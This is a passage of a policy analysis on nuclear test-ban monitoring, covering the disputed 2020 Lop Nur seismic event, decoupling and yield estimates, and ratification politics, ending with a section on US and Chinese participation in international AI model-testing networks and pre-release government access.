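More stations also help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and produces strong compressional waves. An earthquake is a slip along a fault and usually produces stronger shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. But the pattern of an earthquake's waves varies with direction, so an earthquake recorded at only one station can resemble an explosion.

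Another common test compares waves that pass through the Earth with slower waves that travel along its surface. Even this test identifies only about 40% of events as earthquakes, according to *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets*, a 2025 British defence ministry presentation by Ogden, Selby and colleagues. They list past mistakes in both directions, including a Chinese explosion that analysts identified as an earthquake. Very small events seldom produce surface waves strong enough to use.

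### Whether stations inside the suspected state help

The best station for monitoring a country may be outside it. China is very large, and none of its stations in the network is near its test site at Lop Nur. Its two certified seismic stations are at Lanzhou, roughly 1,400 kilometres from the site, and Hailar, roughly 2,500 kilometres from it. The Kazakh station that recorded the 2020 event is about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur.

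Factors other than distance also affect how clearly a station records an event. In February 2022 a magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck close to the test site. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (2022) found that stations in central Asia and Alaska recorded it most clearly, while stations in China had weaker signals relative to the noise, probably because the earthquake sent less energy in their direction.

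Lanzhou and Hailar would therefore help mainly by recording events at Lop Nur from the east, which would make the estimated location of any event they detected more accurate. They might miss the smallest events. A station in Xinjiang, the region that contains the test site, would be far more useful. China presumably has recordings from its own earthquake stations there, but those stations are not part of the treaty's network.

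### Radioactive evidence

Radioactive gases and particles can show that an explosion was nuclear, which seismic data alone cannot do. According to CTBTO, the Commission's noble gas equipment was the only system to detect radioactivity linked to North Korea's February 2013 test.

An outage at a radionuclide station can be more serious than one at a seismic station, because the air that passes during the outage may not reach another station before the most useful xenon isotopes decay, which happens within days or weeks.

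### The dispute over 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had "conducted nuclear explosive tests" and was preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tonnes (Michigan Public, 2026). He dated only one test, to 22 June 2020, and said China had muffled it. Liang notes that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory.

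Robert Floyd, the head of the Secretariat, replied the same day. He said the network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the date of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. Rodgers and Bermudez reproduce his statement in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented the seismic evidence at the Hudson Institute in Washington. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), he said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 UTC, and that there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identifies the station as PS23, which is at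 Makanchi and belongs to the Commission's network. DiNanno was relying on data from a Commission station, although he had criticised US funding of the Commission.

Floyd then issued a second statement, saying the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at the time Yeaw gave (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below the 500-tonne level, so it was not possible to assess their cause with confidence from this data alone.

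Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd did not mention these events the first time. The most likely reason is that they were too small for the centre's normal bulletins. Kitov found only one event in the reviewed bulletin for the region that day, at 10:38 UTC. This is almost certainly the magnitude 4.1 event that Rodgers and Bermudez place about 200 kilometres from the test site and 10 kilometres underground, much deeper than a test would be. Once Yeaw made the exact time public, the Secretariat knew which few seconds of data to examine.

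China's Foreign Ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was making up a pretext to resume its own testing. China has not published seismic data to support its denial, although data from its stations in Xinjiang might support it.

### What independent analysts found

NORSAR, the Norwegian seismology foundation, also found the 09:18 signal. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which fits an explosion. But natural earthquakes can look the same, especially in data from only one good station, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. Osugi reports that only the Kazakh station had detected the events.

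The event is harder to interpret because there were two signals. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, suggests that the first was an explosion in an underground cavity and the second was the cavity collapsing. Yeaw described "a singular explosion". In a post quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, the seismologist Steven Gibbons found that the two signals came from a similar direction, which is consistent with SWP's explanation.

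The Commission's coordinates do not fit a cavity collapse. They place the two events about 59 kilometres apart, whereas a cavity would collapse where the explosion had been. Osugi also puts the coordinates more than 100 kilometres from the test site, while SWP places the event beneath it. But coordinates based on only one station could easily be wrong by that much, so they do not rule out a collapse or prove that the event happened away from the test site.

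Kitov searched the network's data for 21 to 23 June with 76 templates and found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. None stood out as a test. Most were in areas with known earthquakes or industrial activity, and 20 of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining. But the search was not well suited to finding a nuclear test. The templates came from bulletins that start in 2003, seven years after China's last acknowledged test, so none recorded a known Chinese nuclear explosion. Kitov also did not know the exact time of the alleged test, and no analyst had yet checked the 30 events.

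Satellite images have not resolved the question. Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. A test there might have left no visible sign, or China might have tested in another part of the site. ROLES, a research group at the University of Tokyo, reports that new horizontal tunnels were visible in satellite images by 2021 at the latest. The tunnels show that China is investing in the site, but the United States also conducts permitted experiments in tunnels at its own former test site.

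The United States may have better evidence that it has not released. United24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban* cites a March 2026 Washington Post report that American intelligence agencies believe China has conducted a series of very small tests. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the government had anything beyond the seismic readings. The public evidence makes an explosion plausible but only weakly supports the claim that it was nuclear.

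### Were the Chinese stations sending data?

The public record does not show whether the Chinese stations were sending data on 22 June 2020, because the Commission gave its assurance about uninterrupted data two months earlier.

The stations were probably sending data. Their operators had contracts by then, and in press accounts of their remarks, neither DiNanno nor Yeaw claimed that the stations were off. American officials had complained about blocked Chinese data before, so they would have had good reason to mention another gap.

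It is also unclear whether anyone has used the Chinese data. Kitov used all the network's available stations but did not list them. If Hailar and Lanzhou were working, the signal was probably too weak to stand out there. Even that would be useful, because the absence of a signal at a working station limits how large the event could have been in that direction. Any signatory could find out by requesting the day's recordings from Vienna. The Commission could also publish a list of the stations that were sending data, which would not require it to judge what caused the event.

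### How large a test could it have been?

For an explosion in close contact with hard rock, seismologists often use this relationship between magnitude and yield:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

Subtracting 4.45 from 2.75 gives −1.70, and dividing by 0.75 gives −2.27. The yield is therefore 10 to the power of −2.27, or 0.0054 kilotons, which is about 5 tonnes of TNT.

The formula fits other published figures reasonably well. China's largest underground test, in May 1992, had an estimated yield of 660 kilotons. If this was the magnitude 6.5 test, the formula gives about 540 kilotons. That check is partly circular, because foreign estimates of Chinese yields depend heavily on magnitudes. The formula also converts the Commission's 500-tonne threshold to magnitude 4.2, close to the 4.0 at which Kitov found the bulletins becoming incomplete. But both checks involve explosions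 far larger than 5 tonnes, and the relationship may not hold at that size.

China could have tested a larger device if it had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique known as decoupling. The hot gas expands before it reaches the cavity walls, so it pushes on the rock less violently and puts less energy into seismic waves. The decoupling factor is the actual yield divided by the apparent yield.

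The largest reduction on record was a factor of 70, in a salt dome, according to a 2012 US National Academies report cited by Liang, which gives 20 to 40 for hard rock. Kitov gives about 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities, which are easier to dig than spherical ones but muffle an explosion less.

This table shows the yields, in tonnes, that would produce a magnitude 2.75 event. The first constant in the formula depends mainly on the local rock, and each row uses a different value for it.

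| First constant | No decoupling | Tunnel (5–10) | Cavity in hard rock (20–40) | Cavity in salt (70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.65 | 3 | 15–30 | 60–120 | 210 |
| 4.45 | 5 | 27–54 | 110–220 | 380 |
| 4.25 | 10 | 50–100 | 200–400 | 700 |
| 4.05 | 18 | 90–180 | 370–740 | 1,290 |

An error of 0.2 in the measured magnitude has the same effect as moving one row. Changing the second constant from 0.75 to 0.85 also doubles the yield without decoupling, to about 10 tonnes. Published estimates are within this range. NORSAR puts the yield without decoupling at 3 to 15 tonnes, and SWP reports that the State Department puts it at 10 tonnes.

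The factor of 70 is probably too high for Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez consider the site suitable for decoupling because it is built into a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock. A dry lake bed also differs from the thick underground salt of the American experiment. A spherical cavity in hard rock would imply a yield of roughly 100 to 400 tonnes, using the formula's usual constant or the State Department's estimate.

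China would have needed to dig a large cavity for this. Kitov says a 1-kiloton explosion needs one about 20 metres in radius. If the volume rises in proportion to the yield, a 220-tonne test would need a radius of about 12 metres and require removing more than 7,000 cubic metres of rock. That is feasible for a country with an active tunnelling programme, but a test team could not be sure beforehand how well the cavity would muffle the explosion. The National Academies report describes this uncertainty as a serious technical challenge for anyone trying to cheat.

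SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes would point strongly to a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. But SWP reaches that estimate only by assuming that China decoupled the explosion, which is part of what the United States needs to prove. Without decoupling, a few tonnes of ordinary explosives could produce the same seismic signal.

Even so, the possibility matters for the test ban. According to the National Academies report, tests below 100 tonnes can help a state develop simple low-yield devices and check that its weapons are safe. Tests between 100 tonnes and 1 kiloton could help it work on better weapon designs. A state could carry out such tests below the network's normal threshold, with or without decoupling.

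Research on decoupling may improve analysts' estimates. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (Singh, 2026) reports that the underground chemical explosion in Nevada on 30 September 2026 was meant to improve detection, particularly of decoupled tests. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that similar American experiments between 2021 and 2023 may explain why DiNanno was more definite than earlier officials.

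### What more data could settle

Recordings from stations closer to Lop Nur could show whether the two signals came from the same place and whether that place was inside the test site. They could also give a better estimate of depth. If the event was several kilometres down, it was almost certainly an earthquake. Measurements from several directions would also help tell the two apart, because an explosion first pushes the ground outward in every direction, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others.

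China could provide much of this evidence by releasing recordings from its national stations, without ratifying the treaty or admitting an inspector. It may not want to, because the recordings could reveal other activities at the site, and other governments might then ask for recordings after every small tremor.

Better seismic data could not show whether an explosion was nuclear, or how much a cavity had muffled it. Radionuclide data from the following days might show that it was nuclear, but Osugi notes that nobody has announced such a detection. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence against a nuclear test, since a small, deep one may leak very little. Kitov thinks gas would probably escape through cracks in hard rock, and that only thick layers of salt would contain it completely. If so, hard rock would leak more than salt, as well as muffling the explosion less.

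### What would need an inspection

Inspectors could look for the cavity, measure radioactive gas in the soil and, if necessary, drill for debris. They could also set up seismic sensors to detect aftershocks, the tiny tremors that follow an explosion as the broken rock settles. Distant stations can detect some aftershocks of a large test. *Remote monitoring of weak aftershock activity with waveform cross correlation* (2016) describes finding a probable aftershock two days after North Korea's September 2016 test. The 2020 event was barely detectable, so distant stations would almost certainly miss its aftershocks.

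An inspection would have been most useful in the first days and weeks. By 2026 the radioactive xenon from a test in 2020 would have decayed completely, although drilling could still find long-lived fission products in the rock. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) concludes that the delay and the lack of an inspection make it hard to resolve the dispute objectively. It also notes that intelligence agencies can be wrong, as when the CIA mistook an earthquake for a Russian test in 1997.

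Less intrusive powers might also have helped. Osugi argues that if the treaty had been in force, the United States could have asked China for an explanation through formal consultations, and China might have avoided suspicion by giving notice of large chemical explosions. But the treaty's notice measure applies to explosions of 300 tonnes or more. An ordinary chemical explosion of 5 or 10 tonnes would explain the signal but fall far below that threshold.

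Voluntary visits are the nearest substitute for on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force. SWP reports that the Biden administration invited the other four recognised nuclear powers to observe its Nevada site, and that China and Russia declined. The visits the United States and China were discussing in October 2026 might reassure both sides about current activities, but would reveal little about 2020 unless China let the visitors choose where to go and drill there.

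An inspection team would also need better seismic data to know where to look. The treaty's protocol limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres in any direction. The Commission's two estimated positions are 59 kilometres apart, so a single inspection could not cover both.

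## Whether monitoring without ratification makes ratification less likely

The United States receives the network's data without having accepted the test ban as binding law. Some critics of the arrangement could therefore worry that the Commission, by running the network early, has given governments most of what they wanted from the treaty and left them little reason to ratify it. This substitution argument has three premises:

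1. A state that has only signed already receives the data and has a seat in the Commission.
2. Ratifying would add mainly a legal constraint on testing and exposure to inspections.
3. Governments care enough about the data that they would be more likely to ratify if they had to do so to get it.

The opposing view is that taking part in the monitoring strengthens the norm against testing and keeps ratification possible until domestic politics allow it. States do have access to the monitoring without ratifying, but the weakest part of the substitution argument is its assumption that access ever mattered much to the states that have not ratified.

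### What signatories receive

Every signatory has "the right of full access to all monitoring data and data bulletins", according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. The centre sends out automatic lists of events one, four and six hours after they happen, adding data from more stations each time. Analysts issue a corrected bulletin within two days. A reviewed report on a radionuclide sample is ready about three days after the station collects the sample.

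Governments control who can use this material. According to CTBTO's *Secure Web Portal*, each signatory nominates its users through official channels. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, so they cannot nominate anyone.

Outside scientists can apply to the CTBTO for data to use in a research project, but they must sign a confidentiality contract and receive only the data their study needs. The Secretariat's contractors work under a similar limit (CTBTO, 2022).

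| | Ratified | Signed only | Never signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station data and bulletins now | Full | Full | Limited, for approved research |
| Seat in the Commission now | Yes | Yes | No |
| Request an inspection now | No | No | No |
| Station data and bulletins after entry into force | Full | No right as a signatory | No right |
| Request an inspection after entry into force | Yes | No | No |

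The table shows one way the treaty rewards ratification. Once it is in force, the data will go to states parties, as Aust and colleagues explain, so a state that had only signed could lose its access. But this cannot put pressure on the nine Annex 2 holdouts, because the treaty cannot enter into force until they have all ratified. It could affect only the few smaller states outside Annex 2 that have only signed.

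India and Pakistan are a useful test of how much states value the monitoring data. Both could have had full access by signing the treaty, without ratifying it, but neither has signed in thirty years. Signing would probably have obliged them not to test, and they seem to have valued the freedom to test more than the data.

### What ratification would add

If the United States ratified tomorrow, very little would change immediately. Eight other states would still have to ratify before the ban came into force and anyone could request an inspection. This follows from the treaty's entry-into-force rule, and would be true even if the Commission had never operated a monitoring station.

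So the substitution argument has to be judged against a design in which the Commission gave data only to states that had ratified. That would have created a real incentive to ratify, but it would also have seriously weakened the monitoring. The United States and China owe more than two-fifths of the Commission's dues, and the United States and Russia host more than a fifth of its certified facilities. Without access to the data, the United States and China would have had much less reason to pay or to build stations, and the data would have been worth less to everyone else.

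After the treaty enters into force, a party could request inspections and would have to accept them. Arms Control Association's *Now More Than Ever* (2010) used this as its main reply to the idea that the United States already has what it needs. It argued that the United States had taken on most of the treaty's responsibilities by signing, but could not get the full security benefits until the Senate approved the treaty. This argument is right about the responsibilities but somewhat optimistic about the benefits, since Senate approval alone would not bring the treaty into force and make inspections available.

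Opponents of ratification think the right to request an inspection is worth little anyway. In *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, Bailey and Scheber (2011) point out that an inspection needs the votes of 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members, and that the United States has no guaranteed seat on the council. They expect a powerful suspect such as China or Russia to find enough support there to block an inspection or delay it until the evidence has faded.

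If they are right, ratification would add even less to what signatories already have. But the United States, which has publicly accused China of conducting a nuclear test in 2020, currently has no procedure for getting anyone onto the site.

Voluntary visits to test sites could provide part of this benefit early. In 2023, Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe one another's permitted experiments, according to Daryl Kimball's remarks for the Arms Control Association. If the substitution argument is right, such visits could remove another reason to ratify. But refusing them would leave accusations of small tests unresolved while governments waited for a treaty that may not enter into force for decades.

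### Whether the data mattered to the Senate

The best test of the third premise is the Senate's 1999 rejection of the treaty, when the network was barely built and the United States apparently stood to lose access to it. Five days before the vote, the Clinton administration listed access to the network among its five reasons for ratifying. The U.S. State Department's *Why Ratify the CTBT?* (1999) said the United States "should not be deprived of this important asset" and promised data from 31 stations in Russia, 11 in China and 17 in the Middle East, many of which it could not otherwise get data from.

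The Senate voted against ratification even though supporters could still plausibly warn that the country might lose the monitoring data, which suggests that the data were a weak incentive to ratify.

Senators may not have believed the warning, though. The United States was already a member of the CTBTO Preparatory Commission. Almost a year before the vote, the Commission's *Annex 9, Decision on access to IMS data and IDC products* (1998) had dealt with access to data before the treaty's entry into force. A senator could reasonably have expected the network to go ahead whatever the Senate did.

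That expectation proved correct. Two analysts at the conservative Heritage Foundation noted in *International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool* (Spring and Dodge, 2013) that the Commission had certified 274 of the 337 planned facilities by February 2013, and concluded that the United States would keep the benefits of the system even though the treaty was not in force. Since then, the Commission has certified the last of the 31 Russian stations that the State Department had held out as a reward for ratifying, and six of the 11 Chinese ones.

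Bailey and Scheber provide the most direct evidence of substitution. They reviewed the five reasons supporters gave for ratification in 1999 and found that supporters still relied on four of them. Supporters had stopped stressing access to the monitoring network, because the network was nearly complete without American ratification. Provisional operation had therefore removed an argument for ratifying.

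But losing this argument for ratification matters only if it would have won votes, and it had already failed to win enough. Building the network also weakened an argument against ratification. Kimball writes that the 1999 debate centred on whether the United States could maintain its warheads without testing them and whether an unfinished network could catch cheating. Supporters can now point to a working system that detected all six North Korean tests.

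*The logic for US ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, published by Stanford's security research centre, uses advances in detection in this way, arguing that almost any test would be exposed. But it predicts that a White House campaign for ratification would probably fail because of the international climate and domestic politics.

### The National Academies' reviews

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the technical questions in 2002 and 2012. In the first review, they judged that a state probably could not hide a test of more than 1 or 2 kilotons. It could hide a smaller one in some circumstances, and a test below 10 tonnes would probably escape detection.

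The 2012 National Research Council report *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty: Technical Issues for the United States* concluded that experienced nuclear powers would probably need several multi-kiloton explosions before they could deploy strategic weapons of a kind they had never tested. A complete monitoring network, together with national intelligence systems, would probably detect those explosions even if the testing state tried to hide them.

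Both sides in the ratification debate have used these reviews. Kimball cites the 2012 conclusion to argue that the treaty would prevent the most important advances in weapons. Spring and Dodge argue that nobody can verify a ban on explosions of every size, citing the same review's detection limits of a few kilotons worldwide and a few hundred tonnes at well-monitored sites. Bailey and Scheber cite a passage from 2002 in which the experts accepted that Russia could test a 10-tonne weapon in a cavity without detection.

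The growth of the network has thus moved the argument from medium-sized tests to very small ones. It may have persuaded some senators, but the Senate has not voted on the treaty since 1999, so there is no later vote to compare with that one.

### The case that taking part sustains a norm

The European Leadership Network's *Tried and tested* (2025), by former officials and researchers, argues that the treaty has constrained states even though it is not in force. Nearly every state has joined it, and the monitoring makes a secret test risky, so testing has become politically damaging. North Korea is the only state known to have tested since 1998.

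This argument combines the claim that partial participation helps to prevent nuclear testing with the claim that it keeps ratification possible. The two claims need to be assessed separately.

The claim about testing has reasonable support. According to the U.S. State Department's *Congressional Report*, even the Republican senators who defeated the treaty said that they supported the American moratorium and that the Senate might approve a test ban in future. Administrations of both parties then helped to fund the network. Kimball recounts that in May 2020 officials in the first Trump administration discussed a quick test explosion to pressure Russia and China, but the government did not carry one out.

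It is hard to know how much of this restraint is due to the monitoring network. The major powers' moratoria began before the Commission built the network. The European Leadership Network also thinks the United States and Russia would gain little from new tests, since both have extensive data from old ones and can simulate explosions on computers. A state that does not need to test may refrain whether or not there is a norm against testing. Detection probably matters more for a country trying to develop its first advanced weapons, because such a country would need larger tests.

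The claim about ratification fares worse. The number of Annex 2 states that had ratified developed as follows:

| Date | Ratified, of 44 |
|---|---|
| October 1999 | 26 |
| 2011 | 35 |
| April 2022 | 36 |
| September 2026 | 35 |

The 1999 figure comes from the U.S. State Department, the 2011 figure from Bailey and Scheber's list of missing states, and the 2022 figure from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Correcting the Most Serious Mistake* (2022). Half of the 18 missing states ratified in the first 12 years. In the 15 years since, Indonesia has ratified and Russia has revoked its ratification, so there has been no net progress.

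Ratification slowed as the monitoring network neared completion, which would be expected if states treated monitoring as a substitute for ratification. But the states with the fewest objections would have ratified first in any case, leaving those with the strongest objections until last.

The totals for all signatories are also evidence that states do not generally treat access to the data as a substitute for ratifying. Of 188 signatories, 179 (95%) have ratified, although they could have had the data without doing so. Most of them had no nuclear weapons programme, so they gave up little by ratifying. If access without ratification discourages ratification at all, it probably does so only in states for which a binding ban would be a real constraint.

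### Russia's revocation

Russia is the only state to have ratified the treaty and then revoked its ratification. It ratified in 2000, the year after the US Senate's vote, and President Putin signed the revocation law on 2 November 2023. According to TASS, the aim stated in a memo accompanying the law was to restore parity in nuclear arms control commitments. In 2024 the Russian diplomat Mikhail Kondratenkov called the revocation a natural response to the "disparity in obligations" with the United States. He said Russia would reconsider ratification as soon as the United States ratified.

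The disparity had existed for 23 years, so it cannot explain why Russia acted in 2023. Relations with the United States had collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine, and revoking its ratification let Russia show displeasure without testing a nuclear weapon. Russia also risked little by offering to reconsider, because it had concluded that the United States was not interested in ratifying.

Russia has continued to take part in the monitoring. It completed its stations and paid its 2025 dues, and its experts joined the large inspection exercise in Namibia in November 2026, as Robert Floyd confirmed in Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026). According to Zakharova in *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), Putin said in November 2025 that Russia did not plan to depart from its treaty obligations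 but would respond if the United States or another signatory tested.

Supporters of both arguments can use this case. Russia withdrew its ratification and lost nothing within the Commission, where it kept its seat, its vote and its access to data. If that access had depended on ratification, Russia would at least have had something to lose. On the other hand, Russia stayed in the network and has not openly resumed testing, even though it wanted to show its anger at the United States. If the Commission had cut off its access to data, Russia might have shut down its 31 stations in return.

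### The reasons the United States and China give

Bailey and Scheber, two American opponents of ratification, argue that the treaty does not define a nuclear test, so the United States would follow a strict zero-yield rule while Russia or China might carry out small explosions. They also think the United States may one day need tests to develop new warheads or find faults in old ones, and they object to a ban of unlimited duration. A senator who held these views would presumably vote against the treaty even if only ratifiers received the network's data.

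The executive branch has said less. Kimball writes that the first Trump administration did not explain its 2018 decision not to seek ratification, and the second gave no reason in its 2025 statement to the UN.

China's government has said for more than twenty years that it supports the treaty, and it has submitted the treaty to the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, but it has not given a clear public reason for the delay in ratifying. Many foreign analysts assume that China is waiting for the United States, which would fit its interest in avoiding a permanent limit that its larger rival has refused.

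China's early refusal to share all its station data also suggests that it was worried about substitution, because it did not want to reward states that had not committed to the treaty. If China hoped the refusal would encourage ratification, it didn't work. China's stations supplied no regular data before 2014, but the United States did not ratify in those years and has not ratified since. This is only a weak test of the third premise, because the Chinese stations are a small part of the network and the United States has its own means of detecting tests.

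### Ratifying together

Reciprocity is a clearer obstacle to ratification than data is, judging by Russia's statements and perhaps by China's silence. Floyd therefore wants to find a way for China, Russia and the United States to ratify together. He told reporters this when the NPT's 2026 review conference opened, according to the Associated Press' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*.

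The United States, Russia and China could each obtain legislative approval and then wait to deposit their ratifications with the UN until all three were ready. None would have to go first, Russia would have the equal obligations it says it wants, and China would no longer have a reason to wait for the United States.

There is some precedent for one ratification leading to others. The U.S. State Department (1999) wrote in a fact sheet that American ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention had made it easier for Russia, China, Pakistan and Iran to ratify. The department was trying to win Senate votes at the time, so it had reason to overstate the effect.

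The plan would still need 67 votes in the Senate if every senator voted, 19 more than the treaty received in 1999. Simultaneous ratification might win over senators worried about one-sided restraint, but not those who want to keep the option of testing or who expect Russia and China to cheat.

Even if all three ratified, six states would remain. According to the U.S. State Department's *CTBT* (1999), the prime ministers of India and Pakistan gave assurances in 1998 that they would adhere to the treaty under certain conditions. Neither country has signed it. Bailey and Scheber expect North Korea to demand large concessions for ratifying. So joint ratification would not bring the treaty into force by itself, but it would put much more pressure on the remaining states than the ratifiers' regular appeals do.

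### Evidence that could separate the two arguments

Both arguments fit what has happened. The network works, the major powers have not openly tested, and the most important holdouts have not ratified. Someone who believes in norm-building can always say that ratification needs more time, and those who think monitoring substitutes for ratification can reply that the holdouts are content with the current arrangement.

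The public objections to ratification concern the ban itself, but governments do not always give their real reasons, and they would find it awkward to tell countries that have ratified that they already get the benefits without ratifying. Private records would therefore help most. If senators or Chinese officials had written that ratification was unnecessary because they already had the data, that would be strong evidence that monitoring was substituting for ratification.

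Comparing similar states with different access to the data would also provide evidence. Researchers could look at when each signatory began using the data and whether it then became slower to ratify. But all signatories have had the same right of access, and those that use the data most also tend to have the most advanced nuclear technology, so it would be hard to separate the effect of the data from the effect of a weapons programme.

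The clearest test would be to restrict the data to states that have ratified and see whether any others then ratified. But the Commission works by consensus, so the United States, China and Russia could each object. If the other members outvoted them, they could withhold their funding or the data from their stations.

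## How the United States and China take part in joint AI testing

No group of governments has yet built a system for AI like the one the Commission built to monitor nuclear tests. The United States, but not China, belongs to a network of government institutes that works on methods for testing advanced AI. China has founded its own international AI organisation, but its listed functions do not include testing. In September 2026 the two governments held their first AI talks of Trump's second term and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have not agreed to test anything together.

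### What would count as an interim AI body

An interim AI body would be an international body that tests or monitors advanced AI before an AI treaty is in force. Several governments would have to jointly run it, so a national testing office would not qualify even if it shared its findings abroad. The body would also have to examine AI systems itself or collect test results from its members, which a diplomatic forum does not do.

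By this definition no interim AI body exists. Governments have many places to discuss AI, but the forums described here do not test AI systems. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) lists several meetings held within about six weeks. The leaders of the G7 met AI executives at Évian in France. The UN brought all 193 member states to Geneva for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which had a UN scientific panel's first report to work from.

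The United States and China also did not propose an interim AI body in the AI agreements they announced between July and November 2026. Such a body therefore remains hypothetical, and each existing arrangement supplies only part of one.

### The network of government institutes

The closest arrangement is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government.

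The members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They dropped "safety" from the name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the United Kingdom also became the network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a "re-focus" that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name fits the narrower task of agreeing on how to measure AI, which does not commit governments to measuring any particular model or acting on the result.

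The network's members founded it with a mission statement rather than a treaty. AISI and the UK government mention no common budget, dues or permanent staff in their accounts of its work. Each government presumably pays for its own institute, so a member could stop taking part without breaking a legal duty or owing money.

In the network's first year, several institutes ran the same tests on openly available models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, to find out why their results differed. These exercises mainly checked the institutes' own methods. Anyone could download the models, so no company had to hand over anything secret and no government had to vouch for another's access.

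More recently the members have concentrated on written guidance. They finished their first best-practice document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, held alongside a large machine-learning conference. It covers how to choose what to test, keep results comparable, record a test and find faults in it. It also covers capability elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model can give. An institute that gives a model poor instructions or too few tools may wrongly report that the model cannot do something.

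Comparability matters most for joint testing. Two institutes can test the same model and get different scores because one let it run longer or marked the answers more strictly. Until they agree on these details, neither can safely rely on the other's result. But the members wrote the document as advice for independent evaluators, and nobody has to follow it.

### What the institutes share

The members share methods much more readily than sensitive findings. In a paper for the network, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method. Under what it called "selective disclosure", they would withhold data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, cyberattack material and details of how to bypass a model's safeguards.

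Withholding this material makes sense because someone could misuse it, and because a developer could train a model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident, after which the test would no longer measure much. But the withheld material concerns the most serious risks, where governments would most want to check one another's results. In the test-ban network, by contrast, every signatory can get the actual recordings.

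The institutes could still share conclusions or show one another restricted material in private, but how much they do so is not public. A paper by France's institute addresses how to test when time, computing power, access and expertise are short. It recommends first identifying the decision a test will inform, then starting with light tests and running deeper ones only if those find something. A joint body with ten or more governments would have to agree on whose decisions came first.

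Singapore's institute also pointed out that testers may learn little about a product from testing the model it is built on. A model can behave differently once a company connects it to other software, so the institute recommended testing in realistic environments and measuring how the system reached a result as well as the result itself. The members plan to write more guidance, particularly on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

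### The American position, and China's absence

The United States takes part through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST (2026) reported that the "preliminary consensus" reached there reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guidance on automated tests. The network's guidance also builds on earlier publications, and AISI singles out one by NIST as the most notable.

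NIST added that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. This probably helps explain why the administration has stayed in the network, even though it cast the only vote against the test-ban resolution. Membership requires little of it, imposes no limits on American companies and gives its own methods a good chance of becoming the international ones.

China, one of the two countries whose models matter most, is not among the network's ten members. Its scientists can read the published guidance but do not take part in the meetings where the members write it.

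The United States can test many Chinese models without China's cooperation, because Chinese companies often release them openly. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, from CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, reports that some leading Chinese models have proved easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. But this kind of testing starts only after a model is released, so it does not cover what Chinese developers have not released.

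### American access to models before release

The US government has made its own arrangements with the companies for unreleased American models. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

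In practice the companies have had less choice than that implies. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* names the models as Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and says the administration was responding to a hacking incident linked to China. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that the United States now has a de facto licensing system.

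Little is publicly known about how the framework works. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell which models the government has tested, what it looked for, or what result would lead it to object.

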